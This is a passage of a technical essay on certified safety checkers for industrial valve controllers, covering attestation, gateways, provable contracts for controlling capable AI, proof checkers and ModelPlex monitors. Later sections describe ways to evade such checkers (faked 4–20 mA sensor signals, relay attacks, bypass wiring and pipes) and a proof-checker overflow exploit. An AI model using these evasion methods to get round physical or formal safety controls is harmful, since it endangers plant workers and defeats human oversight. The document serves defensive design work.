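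Memory is the main obstacle on the valve controller. PISTIS takes up 19.5 kB of the 32 KB of flash. Allowing for the 41% growth from conversion, only applications that start out smaller than about 9 KB would fit in the rest.

With PISTIS, the verifier has to trust that a technician installed the genuine trusted program, with the right key, on the right chip. Grisafi and colleagues proved the design of the memory protection correct, but not the code that implements it. They exclude physical attacks, and PISTIS does not prevent control-flow attacks within an approved application.

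The PISTIS compiler has to process the source or assembly code, which a plant normally does not have for a drive it bought, so in practice only the equipment's maker could install PISTIS.

### Adding a chip or a gateway

A plant or a repair company could add a secure element to an old circuit board. The controller would then have a key that malware cannot copy, and the server could recognise the device. But, as with a TPM, malware on the main processor could still get the secure element to sign false measurements. Anyone with access to the board could also move the chip to another device.

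Replacing the flash memory would do more. Mattoon describes Authenta, Micron flash memory that supports DICE-based identities, and Micron's plans to help customers retrofit old systems with it. If the memory chip measures its own contents, the main processor's software cannot falsify the measurement. But the processor could still run different code from its internal memory. This option also works only on boards that keep their program in a separate chip, and the valve controller's board does not.

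A gateway needs no change to the old equipment. The plant connects the valve controller only to a small industrial computer, which receives all commands from the network and runs the checker. Eurotech, an industrial computer maker, uses a TPM in such devices to protect their identity keys. The TPM can also sign measurements of the gateway's software for the safety office. Danfoss already places gateways between older drives and its remote monitoring service, though that service collects data and does not check commands.

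The evidence then describes only the gateway, and the controller behind it could be running anything. The link between them is also weak. On the FC drives, access rules do not apply to commands that arrive over the industrial network, so a drive would obey another device on the same cable. Danfoss recommends locking the drives in an enclosure and removing their control panels, which would help against outsiders but not against the operator, who has the keys.

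The gateway would be more useful with its own pressure sensor and a physical way to stop the equipment. On the valve, this could be a solenoid that releases the air, letting a spring move the valve to its safe position. Many drives have a similar input, called Safe Torque Off, that stops the motor from producing torque. The gateway could then respond to pressure above the limit even if malware on the valve controller ignored its commands. The safety office would still have to trust the sensor and the wiring, and the method works only where one position is always safe.

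## A certified checker inside an actuator

A checker inside the valve controller has no cable between it and the output that moves the valve, so it avoids the gateway's weak point. Some AI safety researchers want checkers like this in all kinds of dangerous equipment, so that a machine rejects a forbidden command whether it comes from an operator, a hacker or an AI system.

### Provable contracts

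Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this arrangement a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. They expect future AI systems to match the best human hackers and to manipulate the people who guard dangerous facilities, so they want safeguards that rely on neither the AI's goals nor a human guard. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order, without first receiving a proof that the action was safe.

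Even when a proof is extremely hard to find, it is easy to check. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker written in about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for the proof, and people would need to understand only the rule and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

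A provable contract can also check something simpler than a full proof, such as a cryptographic signature. On the valve controller, a "meta-contract", which governs changes to other contracts, could allow a new pressure limit only if both the safety office and the inspector had authenticated it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the valve, the world model would describe how the downstream pressure responds to the valve's position, and the specification would be that the pressure never exceeds 6 bar. If the model is wrong, the pipe can burst even though the proof is valid.

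### What the critics say

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

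Dickson also doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models of the most serious dangers. He argues that researchers would have to simulate whole human bodies for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. A commenter on the article objected that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make particular known pathogens. Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects much stronger attackers and much better AI mathematics within a decade.

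Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that systems restricted to provable methods could not compete with generally capable AI. This objection has less force against a checker in a valve, because the checker does not restrict how the AI sending the commands works.

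The modelling objection is also weaker here. The valve's rule involves one pressure and one moving part, and engineers already have good equations for both, whereas a virus interacts with a whole body. Dickson's last objection is the serious one for the valve. Even if the proof is correct, people still need to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and he concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspection.

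Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only way to control a very capable AI. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a capable attacker will find it. This is right in principle for a mathematical description of the valve controller, but the attacker may use something the description leaves out. For example, the voltage glitches that defeated the RP2350's protections would not contradict any theorem about its program.

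### Checking a full proof

The closest existing example of a machine that requires proofs is in the Linux kernel, which lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, after automatically checking that they are safe. The check rejects some safe programs because it tracks the range of each value separately.

Suppose a program writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer, and then writes up to 800 − n more bytes directly after them. The kernel works out that n and 800 − n can each be as large as 800, concludes that the second write might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program. A proof can supply the missing fact that n + (800 − n) is always 800. If P is everything known about the program at that point and C is the safety condition, the proof has to show that

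P ∧ ¬C

is impossible. For this example, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. On the valve controller, P could contain the pressure reading and the world model, and C the 6-bar limit.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) examined an existing proof checker for the kernel, about 5,000 lines of C, and found 13 bugs. One rule assumed that products never overflow, but in signed 8-bit arithmetic 64 × 2 gives −128 instead of 128. The paper used this error to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted as evidence for any claim.

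Keel, the replacement checker, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. It also limits its time and memory in proportion to the input's size and rejects any certificate that exceeds either limit, so an attacker cannot make it run indefinitely. The AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write Keel's proofs, which run to more than 65,000 lines for the two parts that connect the C code to its specification. Their contribution supports Omohundro's expectation that AI will make proofs easier to produce. The 13 bugs show that requiring a proof achieves little if the checker is wrong.

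Even with Keel, the kernel has to trust the code that states the claim, the mathematical model of C, the tool that prints the C code, and the compiler. A valve controller would also have to trust its pressure sensor.

On a server, Keel checked 98.6% of certificates in 12 to 13 microseconds each. At about 3 GHz, that is up to 39,000 cycles, which would take about 5 milliseconds at 8 MHz. A 16-bit processor needs several instructions for each 32-bit operation, so tens of milliseconds is more realistic. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because Keel's peak use was 13 KB for the median certificate, more than many MSP430 chips have.

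Metamath's checker is much shorter, but running Python on a microcontroller also takes space. *Femto-Containers* (Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, takes 101 KB of program memory, three times what the valve controller has. A checker written in C would take much less space, but the controller would still need every earlier theorem that a proof relies on.

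### Checking types and memory accesses

A controller can check a much simpler property, such as whether a program stays within its own memory. Smart cards that run Java Card programs need this kind of check when a bank or phone company loads a new program. The usual way to check that a program handles its data correctly is to record the type of every variable at every point the program can branch to. With 20 variables, 50 such points and 3 bytes per type, the record takes 3,000 bytes.

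In 2002 Xavier Leroy, who also created CompCert, found a way to reduce the memory this check needs. A computer outside the card first rewrites the program so that each variable keeps the same type throughout and no temporary values remain on the stack at a branch. The card then needs to store only one type per variable, which takes 60 bytes in this example, plus a little for the stack. The card still checks the rewritten program itself, so a mistake by the outside computer can only cause the card to reject the program.

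Zandberg and colleagues apply a similar idea to 32-bit microcontrollers. The controller runs small eBPF programs in a virtual machine, a program that carries out another program's instructions one by one. Before a program's first run, the controller checks that every jump stays inside the program and that every instruction uses only registers that exist. It also limits the number of instructions and branches. With limits of 200 instructions and 20 branches, for example, a program can execute at most 200 × 20 = 4,000 instructions. During the run, the virtual machine checks every memory access against a list of permitted regions and stops the program if it tries to access memory outside them.

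The critical code is about 500 lines of C. Zandberg and colleagues proved that their verified version, CertFC, cannot access memory outside the permitted regions or execute an instruction with undefined results. On an Arm Cortex-M4, CertFC uses 1,378 bytes of program memory and 672 bytes of working memory. It needs less than half the program memory of the unverified version but runs more slowly.

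The main drawback of this approach is that it is slow. A checksum that took 27 microseconds in ordinary machine code took 2,133 in rBPF, the virtual machine CertFC builds on. *Minimal Virtual Machines on IoT Microcontrollers* (2020), which introduced rBPF, advises against running real-time applications inside it. A motor's current loop should therefore stay outside the virtual machine.

This check does not take pressure into account. But programs in the virtual machine can only use the hardware by calling the operating system, so on the valve controller, the function that moves the valve could apply the pressure rule. The plant could then load new control programs without having each one certified, provided the operating system itself was sound.

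### Checking a number

The cheapest option is to do the difficult proof once, before installation, and leave the controller with a short calculation. Mitsch and Platzer, in *ModelPlex*, derive such calculations automatically from a proof about a physical model. Their method produces three kinds of monitor:

- A **controller monitor** checks whether a command is one of those that the proof covers.
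- A **model monitor** checks whether the machine is behaving as the model predicts.
- A **prediction monitor** checks whether the machine will stay safe until the next check, despite small disturbances.

For the valve, suppose the pressure rises at a rate of at most a × u, where u is the opening, from 0 for shut to 1 for fully open. The checker runs every T seconds, the valve closes at speed v, the sensor's error is at most e, and the limit is L. If p is the measured pressure, the checker can approve an opening u when

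p + e + a·u·T + a·u²/(2v) ≤ L

The third term is the most that the pressure can rise before the next check. The fourth is the rise while the valve closes, which takes u/v seconds at an average opening of u/2. If the valve is already further open than commanded, u must be its current opening.

Suppose the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second with the valve fully open, the valve takes 5 seconds to close, the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.05 bar. With a 6-bar limit, the checker can approve a full opening only up to a reading of 4.65 bar, and a half opening up to 5.61 bar. If the checker waited until 6 bar to close a fully open valve, the pressure could rise by another 1.25 bar before the valve shut.

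The model monitor would compare successive readings. At half opening, two readings 0.1 seconds apart should differ by no more than 0.125 bar, including sensor error. If they differ by more, another pump may be feeding the pipe or the sensor may be faulty, and the proof no longer applies.

The formula uses exact real numbers, but the controller uses 16-bit integers. If the program stores the opening in thousandths, a full opening is 1,000 and its square is 1,000,000. A 16-bit register keeps only the low 16 bits, which equal 16,960, so the allowance for closing shrinks from 1.25 bar to 0.02 bar. The checker would then approve a full opening at 5.87 bar, and the pressure could go above 7 bar. This is the same kind of error as the overflow in the Linux proof checker.

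Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that ModelPlex's monitors have this gap. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) close it in *VeriPhy* by automatically turning a proved physical model into a program, with a proof that the safety result survives rounding and compilation. They tested it on ordinary robot hardware. VeriPhy relies on three separate proof tools, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified checker that reduces how much of this software people have to trust.

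The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and monitors check this while the machine runs. This partly answers Dickson, because the controller can detect when the equations stop fitting, although perhaps too late.

Neither CompCert nor VeriPhy's compiler supports the 16-bit valve controller, so a certifier would have to examine the binary. The calculation needs only a few multiplications and comparisons, so it should take fewer than 1,000 cycles, or about 0.1 milliseconds at 8 MHz.

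### Accepting another computer's check

The controller can also leave proof checking to a server in the plant. The server then sends the approved command with a MAC, and the controller only has to verify the MAC. This takes about 50 milliseconds and can use the same kind of code and key as attestation.

A server can check rules that a single valve controller can't. Suppose two valves feed chemicals that must never mix. Each controller may accept its own command because its own pressure is low, and an attacker, including a capable AI system, could look for such combinations. The server can monitor both valves and block the command to open the second one. But the controller then has to trust the server, its key and its information about the plant, and it will obey any command if someone takes over the server.

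| What the controller checks | Program memory | Working memory | Time per check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof, with Keel on a server | About 5,000 lines of C in its predecessor | 13 KB at the median | 12 to 13 µs for most proofs | The stated claim, the compiler and the sensor |
| Memory accesses, with CertFC on a Cortex-M4 | 1.4 KB | 0.7 KB | 2 ms or more for a 360-byte checksum | The list of permitted regions and the operating system |
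| Proved limit on the valve controller (estimate) | Under 1 KB | Under 100 bytes | 0.1 ms | The physical model, the sensor and the binary |
| MAC from a server, with VRASED's code | 4.5 KB | 2.3 KB | 50 ms | The server, its key and its data |

The best choice for the valve is probably to combine the last two. The server authorises the command and checks the rules that involve other equipment, while the controller applies the pressure limit to every command, even a correctly authenticated one. If an attacker on the network delays a genuine command until the pressure has risen, the local limit still blocks it.

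Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a device could remember which proofs it has already checked, so that it checks each program only once. This works for programs but not directly for commands, because the pressure is different each time. The proved limit avoids this problem because its proof covers all pressures in advance.

A motor drive would need the same division. Its current loop runs every 100 microseconds, too often for a controller of this kind to verify a MAC in each cycle. The server could instead authorise a maximum speed and torque once a minute, and the drive could check each adjustment against those limits in about a microsecond.

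### From power-on to motion

Suppose the valve controller's hardware reserves the valve output, the pressure sensor and a timer for the checker, as TrustLite and Sancus can. The controller uses DICE with shared keys because signatures are slow on this chip. It communicates over a 9,600-bit-per-second serial line. A spring closes the valve when there is no air pressure to hold it open.

| Step | What happens | Time | Response to a failure |
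|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | The controller measures its firmware and derives its keys | About 4 s | The spring keeps the valve shut |
| Report | The server sends a nonce and the controller answers with a MAC | 50 ms to compute, 67 ms to send | The plant cuts the valve's air supply |
| Command | The server sends an opening, a counter and a MAC | 40 ms to send, 50 ms to verify | The controller ignores the command |
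| Check | The checker reads the pressure and applies the limit | 0.1 ms, repeated every 100 ms | The checker closes the valve |
| Motion | The valve moves and the checker compares its position with the command | Up to 5 s | The checker closes the valve and raises an alarm |

The valve starts to move within about 0.2 seconds of the server sending a command, including the wait for the next check. That delay is short compared with the 5 seconds the valve takes to move.

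DICE does not stop altered firmware from running and holding the valve open. If a report fails, the plant needs a way to cut the air that does not depend on the controller, such as the solenoid described for the gateway.

Attestation must also not delay the checker for too long. Measuring all 32 KB takes 3.6 seconds, and if the checker could not run during that time, the pressure could rise by 1.8 bar with the valve fully open. The controller should therefore measure its firmware only at boot or while the valve is shut. MAC calculations are shorter, but if interrupts are off during them, a report directly followed by a command takes up the whole 100 milliseconds between checks, so the timer should let the checker run between the two.

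The plant's operators also have to decide what happens when the network fails. If an authorisation never expires, an attacker who blocks messages can prevent the server from withdrawing it. If it expires after 10 minutes, the attacker can shut the valve by blocking messages for that long. An authorisation with no expiry is acceptable if the local pressure limit protects against every serious danger, and one that expires is acceptable if an unexpected closure would only cost money.

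### When closing the valve is dangerous

A cooling-water valve on a chemical reactor should normally open when the checker fails, because the reaction may otherwise overheat. For such a valve, the checker's rule has to limit how far the valve may close, and the spring has to push it open.

Closing can also be dangerous because of its speed. When a valve suddenly stops a column of water, the pressure jumps by

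Δp = ρ·c·Δw

where ρ is the density of the water, c the speed of sound in the pipe and Δw the change in the water's speed. For water moving at 2 metres per second, with c at 1,200 metres per second, the jump is 24 bar. In a 3-kilometre pipe, the jump can reach nearly this size if the valve closes within 5 seconds, because a pressure wave needs that long to travel to the far end and back.

The plant could make the valve close in 20 seconds instead. But the allowance for closing in the checker's formula would grow from 1.25 to 5 bar, and the checker could approve a full opening only below 0.9 bar. The checker's designer has to prove that both the approved movements and the emergency closure are safe.

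Other machines have no safe resting position. Cutting the power to a robot joint that is holding a heavy load can drop the load, unless the joint has a brake. A drone that rejects all commands in mid-air will crash. Checking a proof before takeoff, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, is the easy case, because the drone can stay on the ground.

ModelPlex keeps a simpler controller ready and switches to it when a check fails. The drone's main software, perhaps an AI system, could choose the route, and the simpler controller would land the drone if a command broke the rules. But if the model monitor's check fails, the model is wrong, and the proof that the simpler controller is safe may depend on the same model. *ModelPlex* also explains that when nobody can bound what happens between two readings, the monitors detect problems only at the readings. The fail-safe action then reduces the danger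 but does not guarantee safety.

An attacker who can make the checks fail can choose when the machine enters its emergency state. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem in their proposal that devices erase their keys or disable themselves when they detect tampering. A competitor could stop the plant just by shaking the valve enough to trigger the tamper detection.

### Getting around the checker

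The report in the table above comes from a controller with the approved checker, but the plant's safety depends on what happens in the pipe. Exclusive control of the valve output and the sensor removes two ways the report could differ from what happens there. The two could still differ because of the wires, the pipes or the controller's location.

| Attack | Does exclusive control stop it? | What else could help |
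|---|---|---|
| Malware writes to the valve output | Yes | – |
| Malware changes the pressure reading | Yes, if the checker also controls the sensor's circuit | – |
| A second wire drives the power stage | No | Sealing the power stage and controller together |
| Someone replaces the controller | No | The next report, because the key is wrong |
| Someone feeds a false signal into the sensor cable | No | Several sensors and the model monitor |
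| The genuine controller answers from elsewhere | No | Inspection and an independent flow meter |
| Someone opens a pipe around the valve | No | A pressure recorder downstream |

An operator could bypass the checker by wiring a switch to the input of the power stage, which turns the controller's weak signal into the force that moves the valve. The power stage responds to any suitable voltage, so the valve would open while the checker's own output stayed at zero. The checker could detect this by comparing the command with the reading from a position sensor, unless the operator faked that reading too. A better design seals the controller and the power stage in one unit, so that the operator has to break the seal to reach the wire between them. The power stage could also require a MAC with every command, but it would then need a key and a processor, and the wires after it might be open to the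 same attack.

**False readings.** Many pressure sensors report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If this range represents 0 to 10 bar, a current of 8.8 milliamperes means 3 bar. If someone disconnects the sensor and supplies that current instead, the checker will approve a full opening whatever the real pressure is. A technician can do this with an ordinary calibration tool.

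Tegmark and Omohundro call for provably valid sensors and suggest comparing several of them. With three sensors, the checker could use the middle reading, so an attacker would have to fake two. The model monitor helps against a constant false signal if the model also sets a minimum for how fast the pressure should rise when the valve opens. A more careful attacker could calculate and supply the readings that the model predicts. Signed readings would protect the cable but not the small pipe that connects the sensor to the main pipe. That small pipe usually has its own shut-off valve, and an operator who closes it while the pressure is low traps the low pressure at the sensor.

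If someone replaces the controller, the new one doesn't have the old one's key, so its first report fails. This protects the plant only if somebody acts on missing or failed reports. The operator can avoid a failed report by keeping the original controller running.

The earlier example of the genuine controller in a drawer is a relay attack, in which an honest device answers for another one, and it shows Dickson's last objection in practice.

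Timing the controller's answer would not reveal where it is. One clock cycle at 8 MHz lasts 125 nanoseconds, long enough for a radio signal to travel 19 metres and back. Computing the MAC takes about 400,000 cycles, and a difference of a few cycles would hide the distance between the drawer and the pipe.

The safety office could instead ask the controller to make small random valve movements and check for them on a flow meter that the operator does not control. A controller in a drawer with no connection to the valve would fail this test. But the operator could connect the drawer controller's output to the real valve through a switch, let it pass the test, and flip the switch afterwards.

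Repeated surprise tests make this riskier. If the operator bypasses the checker for 10 minutes a day and the office runs 24 tests a day at random times, the chance of a test falling in the bypass on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10/1,440)²⁴ ≈ 15%

and over 30 days it is about 99%. However, each test disturbs the process, and the operator may be able to detect the test command and flip the switch back in time. Comparing the flow with the opening that the controller reports avoids both problems, because it can run all day without moving the valve.

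Many control valves have a bypass pipe with a hand-operated valve, so that technicians can service the main valve without stopping the plant. Someone can defeat the checker by opening the hand valve, without touching any electronics. The inspector could put a numbered seal on the hand valve or install a separate pressure recorder downstream.

The recorder would detect any of these attacks that raised the pressure above 6 bar, provided the operator could not tamper with the recorder or its connection to the pipe. It would also be simpler to certify than a checker and the hardware that isolates it. If the inspector only needs to punish violations, a sealed recorder may be enough. The checker is worth the extra work where a single violation could injure people before anyone reads the record, or where the likely attacker is malware or an AI system that can send commands but has no physical access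 to the equipment.
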